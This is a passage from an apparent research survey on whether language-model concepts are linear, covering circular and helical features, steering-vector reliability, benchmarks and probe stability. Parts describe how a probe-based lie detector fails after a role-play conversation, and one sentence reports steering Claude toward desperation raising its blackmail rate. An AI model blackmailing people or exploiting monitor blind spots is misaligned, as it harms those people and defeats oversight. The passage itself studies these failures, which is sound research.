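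A fixed steering vector cannot shift every day of the week three days forward. On a circle of radius 1, the move from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43), while the move from Saturday to Tuesday is (0.85, 1.76), which points in a quite different direction. The moves for all seven days cancel out, so a difference in means for "three days later" would be zero.

A linear probe can still easily identify a particular day. The dot product with Tuesday's vector, (0.62, 0.78), is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other days, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Tuesday.

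Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in real models. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and looked at the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group held the days of the week and another the months, each arranged around a circle in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts (as location splits into latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (as with breeds of dog).

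To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set its components outside the circle's plane to their averages over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information these models need about which day the question names.

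Features that need more than one direction may be uncommon. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions by how irreducible they seemed, and the circles for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable ones.

### Having a circle without turning it

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic that the circle seems suited to. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that even a model that can do the arithmetic may not use rotation to do it.

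Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which also has the circles. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons in layer 18 that it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers convert 14 to February. They tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output "February". Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. On questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had often computed the right sum, 30, and failed only at the conversion. A circle for the answer does not appear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

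This weakens the argument that cyclic arithmetic needs a cyclic representation, since a model can add along a number scale and then convert the result. It is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the day named in the question but did not show how the model calculates the answer.

### A ring or seven spokes?

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly toward Monday and "very late" moves it toward Wednesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously, including times between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found little evidence that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it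 about as far as clock times did.

They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Time of day has a separate late–early direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle, and a push of the same length along it changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

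Activations for sentences that are uncertain about the day do not fall in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the spoke from the centre to one of the two days. It moved inward along that spoke as the odds became more even, and at an even split it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. This matches Olah's rule of intensity as scaling, which predicts that a less certain Monday lies on the same ray as a certain one.

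Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states that happen to lie around a circle. If so, the best-known concept that does not fit a single direction is close to seven directions in one plane. However, the days are unusually discrete, and the researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers seem better suited to a line, but models add circles to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number a, between 0 and 99, approximately as a fixed matrix times the list

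a, cos(360°a/T), sin(360°a/T)

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle is a spiral, or helix, and they call this version with four circles a generalised helix. The circle of period 10 records the last digit, so 27 and 7 share the angle 252 degrees. The circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

The circles make addition a matter of adding angles. For 27 + 15, the last digits have angles of 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 432, or 72 degrees, the angle for 2. The last digit of 42 is indeed 2. But the model stores cosines and sines instead of angles, and

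cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

contains products, which no linear step can compute. In GPT-J, one of the three models, most of this work happens in the MLPs of layers 14 to 18.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix formula causally by replacing the activation at the number a with the one the formula predicts and measuring how much this raised the score of the right answer to a + b. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the nine leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the formula's success. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the model probably stores more about numbers than the helix captures.

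### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses where to break a line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the line already contains, a number the text doesn't state. It represents this count along a manifold, which is a curve or curved surface, in this case a curve in a space of a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder divides the curve among a family of features, each active for a different stretch, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations.

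Attention heads twist the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles to one another, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. The model therefore uses both a curved representation and a linear decision, and the bending seems to set up that decision.

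### Why bend a line?

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why bending can help. Let z be how warm a day is, from 0 to 1. If a model stores only z, a linear probe can return nothing but a score that rises or falls steadily with warmth. A later layer that needs to detect mild weather wants a score that peaks in the middle. If the model also stores z², which bends the line into a parabola, a probe can compute

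4z − 4z²

which is 0 at both ends and 1 at z = 0.5. Each extra dimension makes more functions of z available to a single linear step, so a model may use several dimensions for a quantity that has only one.

They also asked whether distance along such a curve reflects distance in the concept. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Suppose that when two values of a concept are a small distance d apart, their vectors have a similarity of about 1 − κd², for some constant κ. The vectors are then about √(2κ) × d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along their curve matches the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

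All of this fits a more general linear hypothesis. Modell and colleagues write an activation as

a = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + ρ₃v₃ + …

where ρᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that may point anywhere within that concept's own subspace, depending on the concept's value. If each vᵢ is constant, this is the familiar version with one direction per concept. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the wider sense. A researcher who knows the subspace can still read the concept with a few linear probes and edit it by replacing the part of the activation that lies there.

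### Onions in recurrent networks

Even the wider version of the hypothesis fails in some small networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, so that vector has to hold the whole sequence by the end of the input. The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction, regardless of its position, and recorded the position in the vector's magnitude.

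For example, let symbol A be (1, 0) and symbol B be (0, 1), and give the three positions in a sequence the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA is then

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To decode it, the network outputs the dominant symbol, A, then subtracts A, leaving (0.01, 0.1). Now B dominates, and subtracting it leaves a faint A. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

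A linear probe can find the first symbol but not the last. In the example, the first coordinate is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11 when the last symbol is A, and 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1 when it is B. These values alternate, so no threshold separates them. The second coordinate is always 1.11 minus the first, so it gives the probe no extra information.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ways of changing a symbol in the stored sequence. Two assume linear subspaces, the first with one for each position and the second with one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third, the onion edit, subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled to the size used for that position. The table shows how often each edit made the network output the intended sequence.

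| Length of the network's vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

These are tiny networks of a kind that language models have largely abandoned, and the table shows linear storage taking over as the vector gets longer. The scheme also works only if the network reads its memory in order. Transformers need it less because attention can access earlier tokens without squeezing them all into one vector. Csordás and colleagues concede most of this. But they point out that thirty symbols in nine positions would need nearly 300 directions, which a vector of length 64 can hold only in superposition, and that large language models also have far more features than dimensions. They suspect that onions could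 also form in transformers but did not test this.

### One vector, four tasks

That reply does not apply to Hewitt's experiments, mentioned earlier, because he ran them on ordinary language models with ordinary steering goals. Each experiment tests one of Olah's two rules.

The vector v steered toward a different task at each of four strengths, which violates the rule that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of a behaviour. The vectors v₁ and v₂ violate the rule that adding vectors combines their behaviours, because their sum steered toward an unrelated third task. Someone who tested v₁ and v₂ separately and then applied both would get neither of the expected behaviours.

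It is not hard to see how a network could do this. Suppose three neurons in a later layer respond to a vector added at strength α with max(0, α − 1), max(0, α − 2) and max(0, α − 3). The combination

max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

is 1 at α = 2 and 0 at α = 1, 3 and 4, so it can trigger a behaviour at one strength only. Similarly, if v₁ and v₂ each raise a neuron's input by 1 and the neuron responds only above 1.5, it is silent for either vector alone and active for their sum. It can then start a third behaviour and suppress the first two. Real models have hundreds of thousands of neurons with thresholds of this general kind, and gradient descent can adjust thousands of coordinates of v to exploit them.

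That freedom strengthens the objection that such vectors are unnatural. On this view, if no ordinary text produces activations along v, then v does not represent a concept the model had. Only vectors derived from the model's own activity, such as differences in means and sparse autoencoder directions, should be called features.

A vector can steer well without resembling anything the model computes by itself, so Hewitt's reply that trained vectors steer better than averages does not show that they are natural. He also asks for a definition of naturalness, which is harder to answer, though he allows that one may exist. One possible definition is that a vector is natural if steering with it keeps activations where those from ordinary text lie. But ordinary steering often fails this test too, as the honesty edit example showed, so the definition might exclude many differences in means along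 with Hewitt's vectors.

Matching steering vectors to a sparse autoencoder's features has not provided a definition either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four methods to make steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, broke each vector down into autoencoder features, and checked whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. It was at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Either the steering vectors do not represent their concepts or the autoencoder's features are a poor standard, and both possibilities are a problem for the view that the two kinds of vector are equally natural.

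A better defence of the hypothesis is that Hewitt's results concern its converse. The hypothesis in its usual form is that each concept has a direction. The converse is that each direction has a concept, which can fail even if every concept the model uses is perfectly linear. Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to the habit of relying on linearity. His objection is strong because anyone who adds a vector and describes the result as "more honesty" is assuming the converse.

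### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line from one value to another takes it off the curve. On the circle of days, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), so close to the centre that it hardly represents any day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation along that curve in 50 steps.

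On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes received most of the probability. To measure this, the researchers also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far each path deviated from it.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
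|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it change smoothly, and the paths they found bent in much the same way as the fitted curve.

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same two activations, so the straight one is no worse for simply turning Monday into Thursday. The curved path's advantage is in the intermediate values, and it also depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the same kind of ring at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then changed abruptly, as expected if the days were seven separate states. A smooth change near the output may only reflect how the model converts final activations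 into probabilities.

The method requires a set of values whose order is known in advance. No one has such a set for degrees of honesty, so it is unclear how to fit a curve for the dispositions that matter most for safety, or whether such a curve exists.

### Steering several concepts at once

Developers will often want to change more than one trait, for example to make a model both calmer and less flattering. Let p₁ be a probe for the first trait, and add steering vectors v₁ and v₂ at strengths α₁ and α₂. The first trait's score changes by

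α₁(v₁ · p₁) + α₂(v₂ · p₁)

The second term is interference between vectors. If each vector raises its own trait's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 0.4, adding both at strength 1 raises each score by only 0.6. Increasing both strengths to 1.67 restores the full effect but requires a larger total push. Even without interference, the total push grows as vectors are added, since nine perpendicular vectors of length 1 sum to a vector of length 3. Large pushes tend to degrade the generated text.

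Researchers can correct this kind of interference by solving for the strengths. This would not work in Hewitt's second experiment, where the later layers respond to the combination itself. In practice, combining vectors seems difficult but manageable. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it hard to steer several concepts reliably and proposed improvements. Kocielnik and colleagues were able to combine their vectors for risky behaviour and self-report, which were nearly perpendicular.

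Curved paths can help here too. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned an arbitrary word to each point on a 5-by-5 grid and gave a model long sequences of words produced by a random walk on the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that mirrored the grid. Moving the activations along the sheet changed the model's horizontal position on the grid and left its vertical position almost unchanged, or the reverse. Pushing them in a straight line again made the position jump. However, the grid's two dimensions were independent by design, and traits such as calm and flattery may not be.

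### What each result refutes

Lee and colleagues list the circles, the number spirals and the onions as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. These counterexamples refute different forms of the hypothesis, and Hewitt's results concern a separate claim.

| Result | Claim it refutes | Related claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, spirals and counting curves | Every concept lies along a single line | Every concept has a small subspace in which vectors add and scale |
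| Onions | Every network gives each concept its own direction or subspace | Large transformers do so |
| One vector for four tasks | Any vector that steers toward a behaviour gives more of it when strengthened | Vectors from the model's own activity do so, within some range |
| Two vectors whose sum steers toward a third task | Any two working steering vectors keep their effects when added | Concepts that occur together in ordinary text add up |
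| Jumps on straight paths | A partial push produces an intermediate value | A full push reaches the intended value |

Of the three versions that Park and colleagues distinguished, the subspace version fails for "three days later", because the moves from day to day point in different directions. The measurement version holds for days and numbers, but not for the later symbols in an onion. The intervention version requires only that some suitable steering vector exists for each concept, and Hewitt's results do not refute it. They do show that a vector can pass a test when applied alone at one strength without being suitable.

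## How well do readings and edits hold up in new situations?

Most reports of successful steering give an average over many prompts. That average can rise even if the vector does nothing on some prompts and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Anyone who wants to rely on an edit needs to know how often this happens and whether the edit still works when the prompt, language or model changes.

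### Inputs on which steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. They used two chat models, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion. For each question, they measured the model's propensity toward the behaviour:

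m = score of the option that shows the behaviour − score of the other option

They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Suppose that at strengths −1, 0 and 1, one question gives m = −2, 0 and 2, and another gives m = 1, 0 and −1. The slopes are 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Reporting only the average would make the vector look like a modest success.

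Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled, not from the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B", with a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the answers in the training data, so balancing does not remove these biases.

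The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

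### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training activations. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours in the same Llama model, each from 250 pairs of examples, and tested them on 500 other prompts. Two properties of the training data predicted larger effects and fewer backfires.

One is agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the activation differences that are averaged to make it. If two differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32, so the vector is a poor match for both differences.

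The other is how well the vector separates the examples with the behaviour from those without it:

d′ = (difference between the groups' average scores) / (typical spread within a group)

In the earlier honesty example, the averages are 8.5 and 3.5 and the spread is 0.5, so d′ is 10. If the spread were 5, d′ would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily.

Researchers can calculate both numbers before steering the model. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the model's representation of the behaviour. Low agreement could also mean that the dataset mixes several behaviours, each with a good direction. Seven styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

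Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different test, the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Billa measured how often this gave the correct next token and called that linear accessibility. Across 24 simple concepts, peak accessibility at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen token, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For the continent a place belongs to, peak accessibility was 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts involving odd and even numbers mostly had accessibility below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

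Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the answer from each layer, and sorted the possible outcomes into three cases.

| Logit lens finds the answer | Neural network finds the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works |
| No | Yes | Difference in means fails, but other methods may work |
| Yes | Yes | Difference in means works |

The steering experiments used differences in means, so the statements about other methods are untested predictions. The first statement is probably too strong, because gradient descent can find a vector that produces the right words even if the layer doesn't already represent the answer.

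Unlike the logit lens, an ordinary linear probe did not show where steering would work. It classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, although steering in the early layers had no effect. Steering from London toward Paris also failed at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering traits such as flattery works best near the middle of a model, so the need for a late layer may be specific to concepts that consist of a single next token. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays above 0.8 in others.

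### The same method in other models

The paper that introduces a method often tests it on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. For instance, a researcher shows the model several words with their opposites, extracts a vector from its activations, and inserts that vector while the model reads a new word with no examples. One method uses a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the other uses a task vector, which is the whole activation at one layer.

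The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produce.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose next-token probability rises between an earlier layer, read with the logit lens, and the last layer. It does not edit activations. It improved truthfulness scores for the first Llama models, on which its inventors had tested it, and for Pythia, but did little or nothing for most other models and lowered some scores. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, designs and training stages but could not explain the differences. These methods steer tasks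 and facts, so their failure rates may not carry over to dispositions, but the results show that success in one model is weak evidence of success in another.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Multiple-choice tests can make steering look better than it is. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) reported that contrastive activation addition, when tested on open-ended text against common baselines, was less effective than earlier papers had suggested. They also complained that methods were hard to compare because each had its own datasets.

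*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on the same 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each method had 144 training examples per concept, written by a language model. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

For detection, a method had to score texts that contained the concept above texts that did not. Some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

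For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it to bring in the concept. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while a fluent answer that ignores the instruction gets nothing. The researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. The table shows averages over the layers tested.

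| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit of activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
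| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. Linear probes also detected concepts well but steered badly. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they classified the training texts raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. Prompting improved far more with the larger model than any steering method did.

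The prompting baseline was strong. A language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, and these prompts averaged 93 tokens in a later replication, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). The test also suits prompting, because any chat model can easily mention a bridge when asked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts concern particular words and few are abstract. Results on dispositions are more mixed. In the TruthfulQA experiments by Zou and colleagues, contrast vectors raised the score when an instruction to be truthful did not. In a later study of personality, however, descriptions in the prompt overrode the vectors.

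### Better-trained vectors

Part of the gap between steering and prompting came from how researchers had chosen or trained the vectors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected autoencoder features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. This nearly tripled the features' steering score on the same benchmark and made steering with them the best activation-based method at one of the two layers tested. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which substantially narrowed the gap in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

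*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an edit to reproduce what a prompt does to the activations. The edit covers every layer, and its strength varies from token to token. It beat prompting on the benchmark at layer 20 of both Gemma models because its answers expressed the concept more clearly, but in the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the question. The paper also found that models followed instructions more accurately with prompting and steering together than with prompting alone, though some became less coherent.

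### The cost of a stronger push

A stronger push crowds out other information. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so if an activation has length r and we add a perpendicular vector of length α, the original content shrinks to a fraction

r / √(r² + α²)

of its former size in what the layer receives. This is 0.89 when α is half of r, 0.71 when they are equal and 0.32 when α is three times r.

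Wu and colleagues found that, with every steering method, answers became steadily less relevant as steering strength rose. In the earlier of the two layers they tested, the concept first became more prominent and then faded. Weak steering therefore scores badly because the concept is missing, and very strong steering because the answer no longer makes sense. Braun and colleagues collected older results in which steering sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used for training would.

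*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) measured such side effects more broadly. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and averaged the damage over eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to prompts designed to defeat safety training. Stronger effects generally came with more damage. The method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept rating in the larger model by 1.30 points, but the other measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No activation-based method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. This result depends on weighting the eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

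Some weak pushes improved measures unrelated to the target, and pushing in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the target concept is linked to other concepts in the model, since a general effect of weak pushes would not depend on their direction.

They also took the settings that worked best in English and tried them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes in the ratings for the smaller model, with English first and the average of the other languages second.

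| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Method from *Steer Like the LLM* | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference in means introduced the concept just as well in the other languages, but it damaged the answers more than twice as much. A test that measured only the target behaviour would not have shown the extra damage.

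### Factual readings that reverse during a conversation

Reading a concept does not damage the text, but the reading itself can become wrong as a conversation develops. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and trained a logistic regression probe to tell from the activation at "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was factual. Their measure, the margin, is the total over all questions of

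score of the true answer − score of the false answer

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the false answers as more factual.

In a first test, the researchers used a short exchange to tell the model that it was "opposite day" and give it examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative even for basic science questions. This probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

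They then fed the model two prewritten conversations, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

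| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Suppose a lie detector uses a fixed vector and a threshold of zero, and initially scores a true answer at 3 and a false one at −3. If the conversation shifts those scores to −1 and 2, the detector flags the true answer and passes the false one. It would then fail on the topic on which the model has started to say false things. Testing it on general facts would not reveal the fault, because the scores for those facts have hardly changed.

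The stable scores for general facts suggest that the direction has not simply rotated. The model seems more likely to have moved certain statements to the other side of it. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role, and several results support this. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the readings switched with the side it was taking. Clearly fictional stories changed the readings much less. On this view, the probe reads what the current character would treat as true, much as the probes in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments detected Alice's opinions.

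Steering was affected too, and in some cases the same push had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. The readings changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter model and only slightly in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may grow with model size. But the study covers only a few conversations, some chosen to be extreme. It also recorded the readings after the answer, so it does not show that they influence what the model says.

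### Do larger models resist steering?

A model might also correct the effects of an edit while writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while using a sparse autoencoder direction to push them toward an unrelated topic. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being pushed toward the topic of body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the push continued.

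The large model restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered trials and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering makes the text incoherent. Telling the large model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

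The model may have been reacting to its own text rather than to the vector. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than a steered copy did. But reacting to the text does not fully explain how the model stayed on topic afterwards, because its answers improved about twice as much after it corrected itself as they did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

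Steering still succeeded in the great majority of trials. McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of model size from differences in design and training. Unrelated topics are also easy to notice. Steering toward flattery would leave the answer on topic, so a relevance check would not catch it.

A model that can detect an edit may not resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when researchers had added a vector to their activations, and the best model detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training. But on a test of factual questions, the models were easier to steer after this training than before.

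*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that model size may be another obstacle. Its author tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. In larger models, a narrower range of steering strengths changed the answer without ruining the model's coding, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used three factual questions, five coding problems and a very simple steering method. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts in more places, which would make the facts harder to override. Commenters suggested that better steering vectors might still work.

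Other evidence suggests that larger models can be easier to steer. Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 9 in one with 6.9 billion. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, steering slightly toward desperation more than tripled the rate of blackmail. The caracara test required models to contradict a fact they had learned, whereas the blackmail scenario left the model a choice, so the same model could be hard to steer in the first case and easy to steer in the second.

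## Does a successful edit show that the model itself uses that direction?

An edit that makes a model more honest is useful however it works, but its success does not establish that the model normally uses that direction. Researchers often derive a vector from texts that express a concept, correctly predict that adding it will bring the concept out, and infer that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept. The result shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but the prediction would also come true if many unrelated vectors had the same effect, or if the edit worked by a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

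### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose an activation has coordinates (a, b, c) and the later layers compute 2a + b. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 2, and so does adding the perpendicular vector (0, 2, 0). Changing c has no effect, so adding (1, 0, 5) has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 0). A researcher therefore can't tell from the output which vector was added, or which coordinate matters on ordinary text. If a is always 0 on ordinary text and only b varies, then b represents the concept, but adding to a still steers the model.

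Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the observations fit more than one value of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to steering. They approximate the effect of adding αv at one layer by

change in the output scores ≈ αJv

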